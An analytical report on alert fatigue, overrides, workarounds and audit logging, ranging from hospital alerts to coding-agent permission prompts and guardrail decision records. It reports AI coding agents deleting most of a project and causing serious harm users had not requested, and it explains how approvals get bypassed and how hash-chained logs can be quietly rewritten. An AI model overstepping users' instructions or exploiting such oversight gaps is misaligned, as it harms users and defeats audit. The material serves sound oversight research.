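Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much. In Boston, 31% of the override reasons fell under "other", with entries such as the single letter "a". Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but the log does not record whether anyone took any. These entries support Bainbridge's doubt that keeping records keeps people alert.

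Response times give a rough idea of whether people are reading. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore through 66,049 appearances of one reminder, which asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. They dismissed it 91.2% of the time, and 72.5% of all appearances ended in a dismissal within three seconds. Average response time fell from 5.90 seconds on a physician's first exposure to 2.43 seconds on the sixtieth.

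Physicians who dismissed the reminder quickly weren't necessarily being careless. It came back whenever a physician opened the patient's record, until somebody acted on it, so by the sixtieth time there was nothing new to read. The physician might have thought about the catheter five minutes earlier or not at all, and the dismissal would look equally quick.

### Overload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues used logs to compare overload and desensitisation as explanations of alert fatigue. The logs covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, with about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload caused the fatigue, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted fewer of them. If desensitisation caused it, clinicians should have accepted a new alert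 less often as the months passed.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. On this estimate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference. Results for drug alerts were similar but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall.

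The evidence against desensitisation is thinner. Only six new reminders had enough data, and only one showed an early peak followed by a drop. That was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also counted repeats as a sign of overload, reasoning that a repeat carries little information and still takes effort to dismiss. But repeated reminders should also desensitise people, so the result for repeats fits both explanations.

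The Singapore study looked at repetition more directly by giving each physician a habit score, *H*, which starts at zero and changes after every reminder:

*H*(next) = *H* + α × (*a* − *H*),

where *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the reminder and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next reminder, after allowing for stable differences between physicians. The trouble is that the score is just a weighted average of past responses. Habit would make past dismissals predict future ones, but so would a run of patients who really did need their catheters.

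Neither study was an experiment, and Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload does not explain. They suggest that unmeasured differences between patients may be responsible. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. However, removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the average even if nobody pays more attention to the rest.

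The case for cutting repeated alerts is stronger. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert once overrode repeats of it for the same patient 99.9% of the time, so the repeats almost never changed the decision. A guardrail could use its decision records to avoid sending a reviewer the same flag twice. But if the reviewer's first decision was wrong, nobody would get a second chance to notice.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

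Medication alerts appear when software detects a possible problem, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked for permission before running commands or modifying files, whether or not anything looked wrong. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

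Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone does not prove it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public API were irreversible. That estimate covers many agents besides Claude Code, and Claude classified the actions, but it suggests that rejecting 3% of prompts could be more than enough if those included the dangerous commands. In a separate trial, Anthropic tested more directly whether people read the prompts by showing 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command.

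Users behaved very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. There are several plausible reasons. A plan arrives before the work starts, so reading it interrupts nothing, while prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day in the middle of a project. A plan is also easier to check, because the user can compare it with what she asked for without working out what a shell command does. And she may reject a safe plan because she wants the agent to take another approach. This last reason makes the two rates hard to compare, because users often reject a plan to change it but are more likely to reject a command to stop it from running.

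Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python script can run almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had used bypass mode, which turns prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate leaves out everything that ran without a prompt, so it overstates how much people were checking.

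These choices leave different traces. An allow-rule stays in a settings file, where an auditor can find it, but approving a single prompt creates no rule. Bypass mode doesn't add anything to the list of allowed commands, so an auditor who read only that list would miss it and would need a record of which mode each session ran in. Clicking "don't ask again" creates a lasting exception, but Anthropic's 62% combines those clicks with bypass mode, so the number of people who created such an exception can't be determined from it.

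In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks commands in place of the user, and Claude Code ignores any allow-rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The rule stays in the file and takes effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. To tell whether the rule had applied to a particular command, an auditor would also need to know which mode was active at the time.

People who approve fewer actions one by one may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The reasons for interrupting only partly support that interpretation. About a third of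 interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also doesn't help if the agent has already deleted something that can't be restored.

### Harm in manually approved sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans, partly because of a comparison of harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. The comparison used Claude Code sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had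 not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in more auto-mode sessions (72) than manual ones (63), reversing the ranking. Users also chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures are therefore a reason to doubt that a person's approval prevents much harm, but they cannot show that a classifier would have done better in the same sessions.

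Anthropic was more cautious about the comparison in its earlier post. The auto-mode classifier then in use missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who checked every action carefully.

### When staff corrected a faulty score

Child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at telling when their software was wrong. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong data, often zeros in place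 of other values, so some of the scores shown to staff were too high or too low.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the county's data to compare the scores staff had seen with recalculated scores. Staff had investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

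Later decisions suggest that staff were right to investigate the underestimated cases. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of these cases, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in the same score range. But nobody visited the families that staff had screened out, so those decisions can't be checked in the same way.

Staff investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a mandatory label before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, so they had not simply ignored it. But they did not catch every kind of error. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct scores, and they still followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels.

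Staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who heard something alarming in a call would have investigated whatever the score was, and in the data this looks the same as spotting an error. Either way, she needed information other than the score. Staff had the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were not. A reviewer who sees only a guardrail's score and a short reason has no comparable information to check the score against.

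Training may also have mattered, because these workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired afterwards would do as well, or whether explanations of the scores, which the tool did not give, would have helped. If the tool had listed the data behind each score, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking at the original records.

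## Field studies of workarounds and unofficial rules

Usage logs record how often people override a check or switch it off, but seldom why. To learn the reasons, researchers have watched people at work and interviewed them. They have found workarounds and shadow rules, which a log of overrides can easily miss. A workaround is a way of getting work done that avoids the check instead of responding to it. A shadow rule is an exception, allowlist entry or changed threshold that alters what a guardrail does in practice but is missing from the official policy.

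A workaround can become an unofficial rule. Suppose a hospital gives its staff a chatbot with a guardrail. Some false alarms are likely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails on 1,000 harmless clinical questions, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model from Meta, blocked 74 of them. A pharmacist who can't get an answer about a lethal dose complains to the operator, who exempts the pharmacy's questions about doses. The exemption works, so nobody removes it, and a colleague copies it to the emergency department's chatbot. A year later, the official policy still states that the guardrail checks every question, so anyone who investigates a harmful answer will start from a false description of the system.

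That example is invented, because a short search found no published interviews with teams that run language-model guardrails, though some may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies of nurses, security analysts and online moderators, who have worked with automated checks for much longer.

### Workarounds that leave a clean record

In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose, and software warns them if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied such systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, including 29 nurses, and sat in on meetings about the system. They also took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could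 fail, and examined a month of override logs from the other four.

A field study of nurses' barcode scanning found 15 types of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their belt rings so they could scan a patient without going to the bedside. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in a dose. Others took the scanner into the room but left its cart in the corridor, so they could not see the cart's alarm if they had the wrong patient.

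Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some carts didn't fit through the door. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan covered the barcode. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interview and observation studies, lists similar problems, including unusable barcodes and systems too inflexible for clinical work.

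Overrides and workarounds leave different records. A nurse who can't scan a wristband may override the check, and the software prompts her for a reason and logs it. Nurses overrode checks for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patient identifications. But if she scans a copy of the wristband's barcode on the doorjamb, the software logs a successful check of a patient she may not have looked at. An auditor comparing the two entries would probably worry about the override, although it is the accurate one. A tamper-evident log would not help, because the workaround's entry was false when the software wrote it.

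Override rates can therefore understate how often people avoid a check. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on data from four Dutch hospitals. Observers there, who disguised what they were looking for, saw workarounds in 66% of medication administrations, and errors were more common when nurses used them. This figure comes from different hospitals and counts more kinds of behaviour than Koppel and colleagues' override rates, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of how much override rates miss. The workarounds may not have caused the errors, since difficult cases could lead to both.

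Even the honest entries were often too vague to act on. About three quarters of the medication overrides (24,620 of 31,772) recorded only that the scan had failed, so a manager could not tell whether the scanners or the printed labels were at fault.

The barcode check was catching mistakes. Over one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert, or nearly four for every 1,000 medications given or patients identified. Nurses who scanned copied barcodes gave up some of that protection. Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. For example, a nurse might skip a scan to avoid waking a patient or to give an urgent medicine quickly. They did not measure which workarounds led to harm.

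The researchers also suspected that they had missed some workarounds. Staff may already have accepted some as "best practices", in which case the researchers would not have recognised them as workarounds.

### Why people loosen noisy rules

Nurses mostly had to avoid the barcode check because they could not change it, but security staff can often change the checks they work with. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, using software that raises an alarm when traffic matches certain rules. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in the UK.

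The paper's title comes from one analyst's impression that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one respondent estimated that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Many of the alarms that analysts dismissed were what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches what it was written to match, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may correctly spot outdated versions of Java at a company that has decided to keep using them.

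Guardrails, too, probably block some legitimate requests. A rule against discussing lethal doses works as intended when it blocks a pharmacist, so a more accurate classifier would still block her. She needs an exception, and the operator can grant a good one only if they know who she is and why she is asking.

One analyst described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. The analyst thought the rule was poor but said they could not switch it off. With an exception for that product, the rule would stop raising these false alarms but still catch most attacks, which would protect the database better than disabling the rule.

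At one centre, analysts spent time investigating a surge of unfamiliar network traffic, only to learn that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. A shared log of changes could have let them correctly dismiss the alarm in minutes. Analysts also complained about commercial tools that raise an alarm without giving a usable reason, and one said he could not respect such alarms. They had a higher opinion of the rules they had written themselves. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over it, but it does not show that the analysts' own rules were more accurate.

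A sensible exception can go wrong, as it did at the retailer Target in 2013, when attackers stole customers' card details from its network. Target's new detection tool spotted their malware and could have deleted it automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that function off. The alarm went to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, security teams commonly turn off automatic responses because false alarms make them afraid of disrupting the business. Downgrading a block to a warning avoids that disruption, but the protection then depends on somebody acting on the warning.

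The people who maintain the rules face the same choice. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 of them at nine organisations. One organisation's vendor added a rule that treated an old file-sharing protocol as a sign of attack. Many companies still used the protocol for ordinary work, and one interviewee said the rule "broke everything". Customers can't usefully edit a vendor's rule, because the next update undoes their changes. They can switch it off to stop the false alarms, but then they miss any real attack it would have caught. One organisation instead changed noisy rules from blocking traffic to raising an alert.

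All 17 interviewees judged a rule partly by how many alerts it produced, and 16 mentioned false alarms. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. This is understandable, since too many alerts are obvious within minutes, while a missed attack may never be discovered. As a result, people hear far more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too loose, so exceptions that loosen the rules will tend to accumulate over the years. Guardrail operators probably face the same problem, because users complain about blocked questions and rarely report a harmful answer that they wanted.

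Some analysts face the opposite pressure. Those who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Their customers then have to deal with the false alarms and may be the ones who ask for an exception.

Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees asked for better documentation of rules, such as a history of changes, in six of the 17 interviews, more often than for any other improvement. That is good evidence that the people who maintain rules miss this information, but the study did not test whether they would make better decisions with it.

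It is also hard to write down why an exception is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of one security operations centre. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. If security analysts are typical, an auditor who rejects every exception with a weak explanation will reject many good ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a "reason" field will capture only part of what an experienced reviewer knows.

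### Moderators who write their own rules

Volunteers who moderate Reddit's communities use a program called AutoModerator to flag or remove posts that match patterns they choose. These moderators are operators when they write the patterns and reviewers when they approve or remove a single post. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others.

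Moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator and adapted it to their own communities' policies. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported that it saved them time and could spare them some distressing material, but that they still had to correct its mistakes. Jhaver and colleagues saw a need for a shared repository and for audit tools to help moderators tune the program, according to a summary of *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* by Venkatagiri (2020). Sharing would save moderators from solving the same problem twice, but it could also spread an exception to communities that never had the problem it was meant to solve.

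Moderators have trouble fixing their rules even though they can read every line. *ModSandbox* (2023), based on surveys and interviews with AutoModerator users, found that moderators could not estimate in advance what a rule would do and struggled to work out how to update one. When AutoModerator makes a mistake, moderators either correct the decision by hand or change the rule as an afterthought. Correcting it by hand helps one user but leaves the bad rule in place. If moderators keep restoring the same kind of post, they are applying an unwritten rule of their own, and a new moderator who reads only the configuration will not know about it.

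*ModSandbox* proposes letting moderators see a rule's probable mistakes before they put it into use. An operator could similarly test a proposed guardrail exception on past requests. Testing may matter even more for a language-model guardrail, because the effect of a reworded instruction or a new threshold is harder to predict than that of a list of banned words.

AutoModerator's configuration may also be only part of the system. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a more recent study of how Reddit moderators use their review queue, mentions that moderators and researchers often build extra tools to improve flagging. An auditor with AutoModerator's complete rules could therefore still be unable to explain why a particular post reached the queue.

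### Exceptions in coding agents

Coding agents make it very easy to create an exception. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports in which an agent misused its access to files or had a flaw that would let it do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, cover 13 products and come mostly from GitHub, where developers report software faults. In 158 cases the harm had happened, in 49 somebody had demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 involved a weakness without demonstrated harm.

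The way users reviewed the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user what she needed to know, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to her files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. At least six reports involved both problems.

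Zhong and colleagues blame this partly on the prompts. Users faced hundreds in a session, and some turned them all off to get their work done. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach. Sandboxes also blocked legitimate work, such as building or testing a program, and the software then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users disabled the sandbox.

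In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicates. This made sense for the duplicates, but it left every other file unprotected too, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt included an option not to be asked again about that type of editing command, so one click could turn permission for a single edit into a standing rule. About half of active Claude Code users had written similar allow-rules.

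These reports show how exceptions can lead to harm, but not how often, because people rarely post about turning off prompts when nothing goes wrong. It is also unclear how many of the 80 auto-approved actions users would have stopped if prompted, especially if the prompt was uninformative. After the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, an AI agent labelled the causes and the researchers reviewed its labels, so the counts depend partly on judgment. The user's agent or its software also contributed to most of the reported incidents, so it would be unfair to blame users alone.

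### Relaxed checks that the output did not show

The Cursor user knew she had turned off the protection, but people who later depend on a tool's output may have no way of knowing that its protection was off. Two open-source tools had this problem until their maintainers fixed it in releases available by August 2026.

The first, retire.js, scans software for components with known vulnerabilities. It downloads its list of vulnerabilities and normally checks that the list comes from the genuine server, but users could turn that check off. Its machine-readable reports were the same whether the check was on or off, so a colleague who received a clean report could not tell whether the scanner had verified the source of its list.

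Langfuse, a platform for monitoring AI applications, has a built-in agent that can call other tools. Some calls needed a person's approval, but the software waived this for calls that matched an allowlist, a name prefix or a policy for the user's role. It did not log the waiver, so someone reading the record afterwards could see that the call had gone ahead, but not whether anybody had approved it.

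Both fixes kept the exception but added a record of it. Users of retire.js can still turn off the check, but the report now shows that they did. Langfuse still waives approval in the same cases, but it now labels each call as approved by a person, authorised by the conversation or allowed by a policy.

The maintainers of retire.js rejected an earlier version of the complaint because the option was intentional. They agreed to act after seeing that runs with and without the check produced the same report. They added the information to the report files but not to the screen, since the person at the screen had chosen the option and already knew. Langfuse's maintainers approved and merged their change within 19 minutes.

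People seem to agree much more easily on recording an exception than on removing it. Nobody at either project had to decide whether the exception was justified. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the person who reported both works on agent monitoring and chose them to make this point. There is also no evidence yet that people who read the new reports make better decisions.

### When to allow an exception

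Some workarounds fix a bad rule, while others remove a check that people need. A false alarm can prompt either kind, so it is more useful to look at what else an exception lets through than at why someone made it. If the security team exempts the drop table by name, very little else gets past the rule. When the Cursor user turned off protection for all files to get rid of some duplicates, she exposed the whole project.

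An operator who looks only at false alarms can mistake a weaker guardrail for a better one. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation model blocked only two of the 1,000 harmless clinical questions, while Llama Guard blocked 74. But OpenAI's model also let through 594 of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, while Llama Guard let through 15. A hospital that compared only the false alarms might switch to OpenAI's model and conclude that it had fixed the problem.

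How long an exception lasts also matters. Permission to delete duplicates is reasonable for the ten minutes the job takes, but if it stays in force, it will apply to tasks the user had not thought of when she gave it. The same is true of an exemption that a hospital grants during an emergency and then forgets to revoke.

There is a good case for tolerating local exceptions if people record them. Someone writing a rule for thousands of customers can't know that one of them sells drop tables, a product name that looks like a database command. Local staff do know, and the vendor could take months to fix the rule. Records also help the operator find rules that need repair. If ten departments have exempted the same kind of question, the rule is probably wrong, but nobody will notice unless the departments record their exemptions.

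Banning exceptions could also make the records less accurate. A nurse who expects trouble for overriding the barcode check can scan the copy on the doorjamb instead, and her record will look perfect. Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating rules or adding new ones would reduce workarounds. They recommended making the policy easier to follow than to avoid, and coaching staff instead of punishing them. By the same logic, a guardrail operator who wants accurate records should make it quick to ask for an exception and avoid treating every request as misconduct.

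A recorded exception is as dangerous as an unrecorded one until somebody reads the record and acts on it. retire.js will use a false vulnerability list from an impostor's server whether or not the report mentions the missing check. Recording a bad exception may even make it harder to remove, because people could take its presence in an official log as a sign that someone approved it. An expiry date would help, since somebody would have to justify the exception again to keep it.

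Tolerance also makes more sense where people can undo the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the incidents and attacks with a known outcome involved losses that users could not fully recover. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them, so most changes need no permission in advance. But a leaked password can't be taken back, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file and records the answer.

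## What a decision record contains and what it can prove

A decision record is the stored entry for a single verdict. A full record needs about a dozen fields, because reviewers and auditors ask different questions about the same verdict. One field shows whether a person, the conversation or a policy authorised a tool call. Langfuse has labelled each tool call this way since a fix by its maintainers.

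Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "Please refund account 40718265. You charged me twice." Before the message reaches the AI model, a guardrail replaces the account number with the tag {ACCOUNT}. The table shows an invented record of this verdict. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Changing one character of the text gives a different hash, so anyone who has a text can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one in the record.

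| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | When did this happen? |
| System | Refund chatbot, release 31 | Where did it happen? |
| Text before | Hash 9f3a… | Which message did the guardrail check? |
| Change | Characters 23–30 become {ACCOUNT}; hash c04e… | What did the guardrail do to the message? |
| Text after | Hash 71bd… | Which message did the model receive? |
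| Guardrail version | Detector 4.2 | Which program produced the score? |
| Policy version | Privacy policy 17 | Which rules were in force? |
| Threshold | 0.80 | How high did the score have to be? |
| Score | 0.91 | How close was the decision? |
| Rule | Mask bank account numbers | Why did the guardrail act? |
| Verdict | Alter; enforced | What was the outcome, and did it take effect? |
| Approved by | Automatic policy | Did a person look at this case? |
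| Exception | None | Did the normal rule apply? |

Separate version and threshold fields help an operator find out why a verdict changed. Suppose that a month later the same message goes through with its account number intact. A new detector may have given it a lower score, someone may have raised the threshold to 0.95, or a new policy may have dropped the rule. The operator would fix each of these differently, but couldn't tell which had happened if the record had only one version number.

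The record also has to show which policy version ran. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which PayPal's staff and software use AI models. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last version that worked. A record that copied the newest published version number would then be wrong.

PayPal's gateway also shows why the verdict needs more than one word. It can run a new spending rule in shadow mode, where it logs what the rule would have decided without enforcing it. An auditor who didn't notice that the rule was in shadow mode would count refusals that never happened. The gateway also doesn't send a request if a data-protection check can't finish. Unless the record gives that reason, a reviewer could waste time looking for sensitive data in the message.

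The approval field should show whether a person, a saved rule or an automatic policy approved the message. A saved rule reflects a decision somebody made about this kind of case, perhaps months ago, so the record should point to that decision. If an exception applied, the record should name it and give its scope and expiry date. Otherwise an auditor will see that a message broke the policy and got through, but not why.

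### Why alterations need fuller records than blocks

When a guardrail blocks a message, a reviewer needs to know what the message was and why the guardrail stopped it. When a guardrail alters a message and sends it on, the customer and the people who later rely on the answer may not notice the change. Altering a message can also go wrong in more ways than blocking it. The guardrail could mask an order number instead of the account number, or leave two of the eight digits showing. A reviewer can find these mistakes only by comparing the original text with the altered version.

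In *Guarded Commits* (2026), Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues propose storing hashes of the original, the change and the result for every edit. Software applies the change to the original and checks that this produces the recorded result. If a second program had also deleted the words "You charged me twice", the check would fail, because masking the account number wouldn't remove that sentence.

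But a hash only helps someone who still has the text. If the shop keeps no copy of either message, a reviewer has three codes and nothing to compare them with. The record above is a compromise because it gives the position of the change and the replacement tag in plain words. If the shop also stores the masked message, a reviewer can see that eight characters are missing after the word "account" but can't confirm that they were an account number.

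The hash of the original message can also reveal the masked number. Anyone with the masked message could try each of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers in the gap until the hash matched the record, which would take an ordinary computer minutes. The shop can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash and storing the key away from the log.

Some guardrails make changes that they can undo. PayPal's gateway can block or delete personal data, or replace it with a stand-in and restore the original later. A record of such a replacement should also show who restored the data and when, because somebody could misuse it at that point.

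*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that records what an AI agent did. When the system removes a secret from a record, it attaches a signed statement that it did so, without revealing the secret, so that an outside auditor can receive the rest. After a repair, its removal rules caught all 14 types of planted credential in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. The signature can't prove that the rules would catch other types.

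### How hash chains reveal later edits

The person who made a bad decision may be able to edit the record of it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. The chain needs a starting value, since the first entry has no predecessor. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS" in their software, and the standard hash function SHA-256.

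SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. It adds the number in each entry to seven times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits, with 10 as the starting value.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guardrail masks an account number that scored 91 | 91 + 7 × 10 = 161 | 61 |
| 2 | The operator raises the threshold to 95 | 95 + 7 × 61 = 522 | 22 |
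| 3 | The guardrail lets through an account number that scored 91 | 91 + 7 × 22 = 245 | 45 |

Suppose the operator later wants the change to look smaller and edits entry 2 to give a threshold of 92. Its hash should now be 19, but the log still has 22. If the operator corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 should be 24, but the log has 45. Each correction creates a mismatch in the next entry, so the operator has to recalculate every hash that follows.

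Nothing in the chain prevents that. Once the operator recalculates both hashes, the log is consistent again and ends in 24. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 45, where the operator couldn't reach it would notice. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log, but this holds only if the auditor has an outside copy of the latest hash. They do suggest recording hashes with an external timestamping service, which would provide one.

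Another weakness of the toy hash is that many different entries share the same two digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Hash chains are an old idea, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces to a method for timestamping documents, but many products that record AI activity still lack them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven such products in June 2026 and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident.

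A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If faulty software writes "approved by a person" when nobody approved anything, the chain will preserve the false entry. Digital signatures don't solve this. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. NovaFabric captured every expected call to a model or to a tool through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because it didn't yet cover some kinds of event. Gaps can also result from a deliberate choice. If the service that collects metrics for PayPal's gateway fails, requests continue without it, because PayPal doesn't want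 a monitoring fault to stop people working.

An operator can look for gaps in an audit trail by counting the same events in two places. If the chatbot received 10,000 messages and the trail has 9,940 verdicts, 60 messages either skipped the guardrail or went unrecorded. This works only if the two counts come from separate programs, because one faulty program could leave the same messages out of both.

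### Linking verdicts to the people who set the rules

The record of the masked account number gives the threshold as 0.80, but not who chose it or why. To find that out, an auditor needs the link between technical facts and human decisions that Ojewale and colleagues call for. Their audit trail covers an AI model from its selection through training, testing and use.

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software write an entry when, for example, a guardrail acts or somebody changes a setting. The storage layer adds the entries to a hash chain. In the use layer, auditors check and search the chain. Every entry carries standard identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment, so an auditor can find everything that affected one chatbot and put it in order.

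The same trail records people's decisions in three forms. An approval authorises an action, such as releasing a new version. A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal controls, limited in duration or scope. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that testing is complete. Each one records the person responsible, their reason, the systems it covers and any supporting documents. A hospital could record its pharmacy's exemption from a guardrail as a risk waiver. This would make an unofficial rule official and give it an owner and an end date.

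In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital's AI assistant drafts notes after appointments. Months after it is introduced, staff notice that patients with abnormal test results are getting follow-up care late. The trail would show which version wrote the notes and whether anyone had changed its instructions or switched off a guardrail for mandatory sections. If the delays began the week after such a change, investigators would examine that change first. They would still have to read the patients' charts, because the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

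Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of their framework to show that developers could add it to existing software with few changes. A developer attaches one component to the training program and another to the live service, and managers enter approvals and waivers through a separate tool. This shows that the framework is feasible, but they didn't test it with working auditors. They leave some questions for future field experiments, including whether an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour.

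### Making an action wait for its approval

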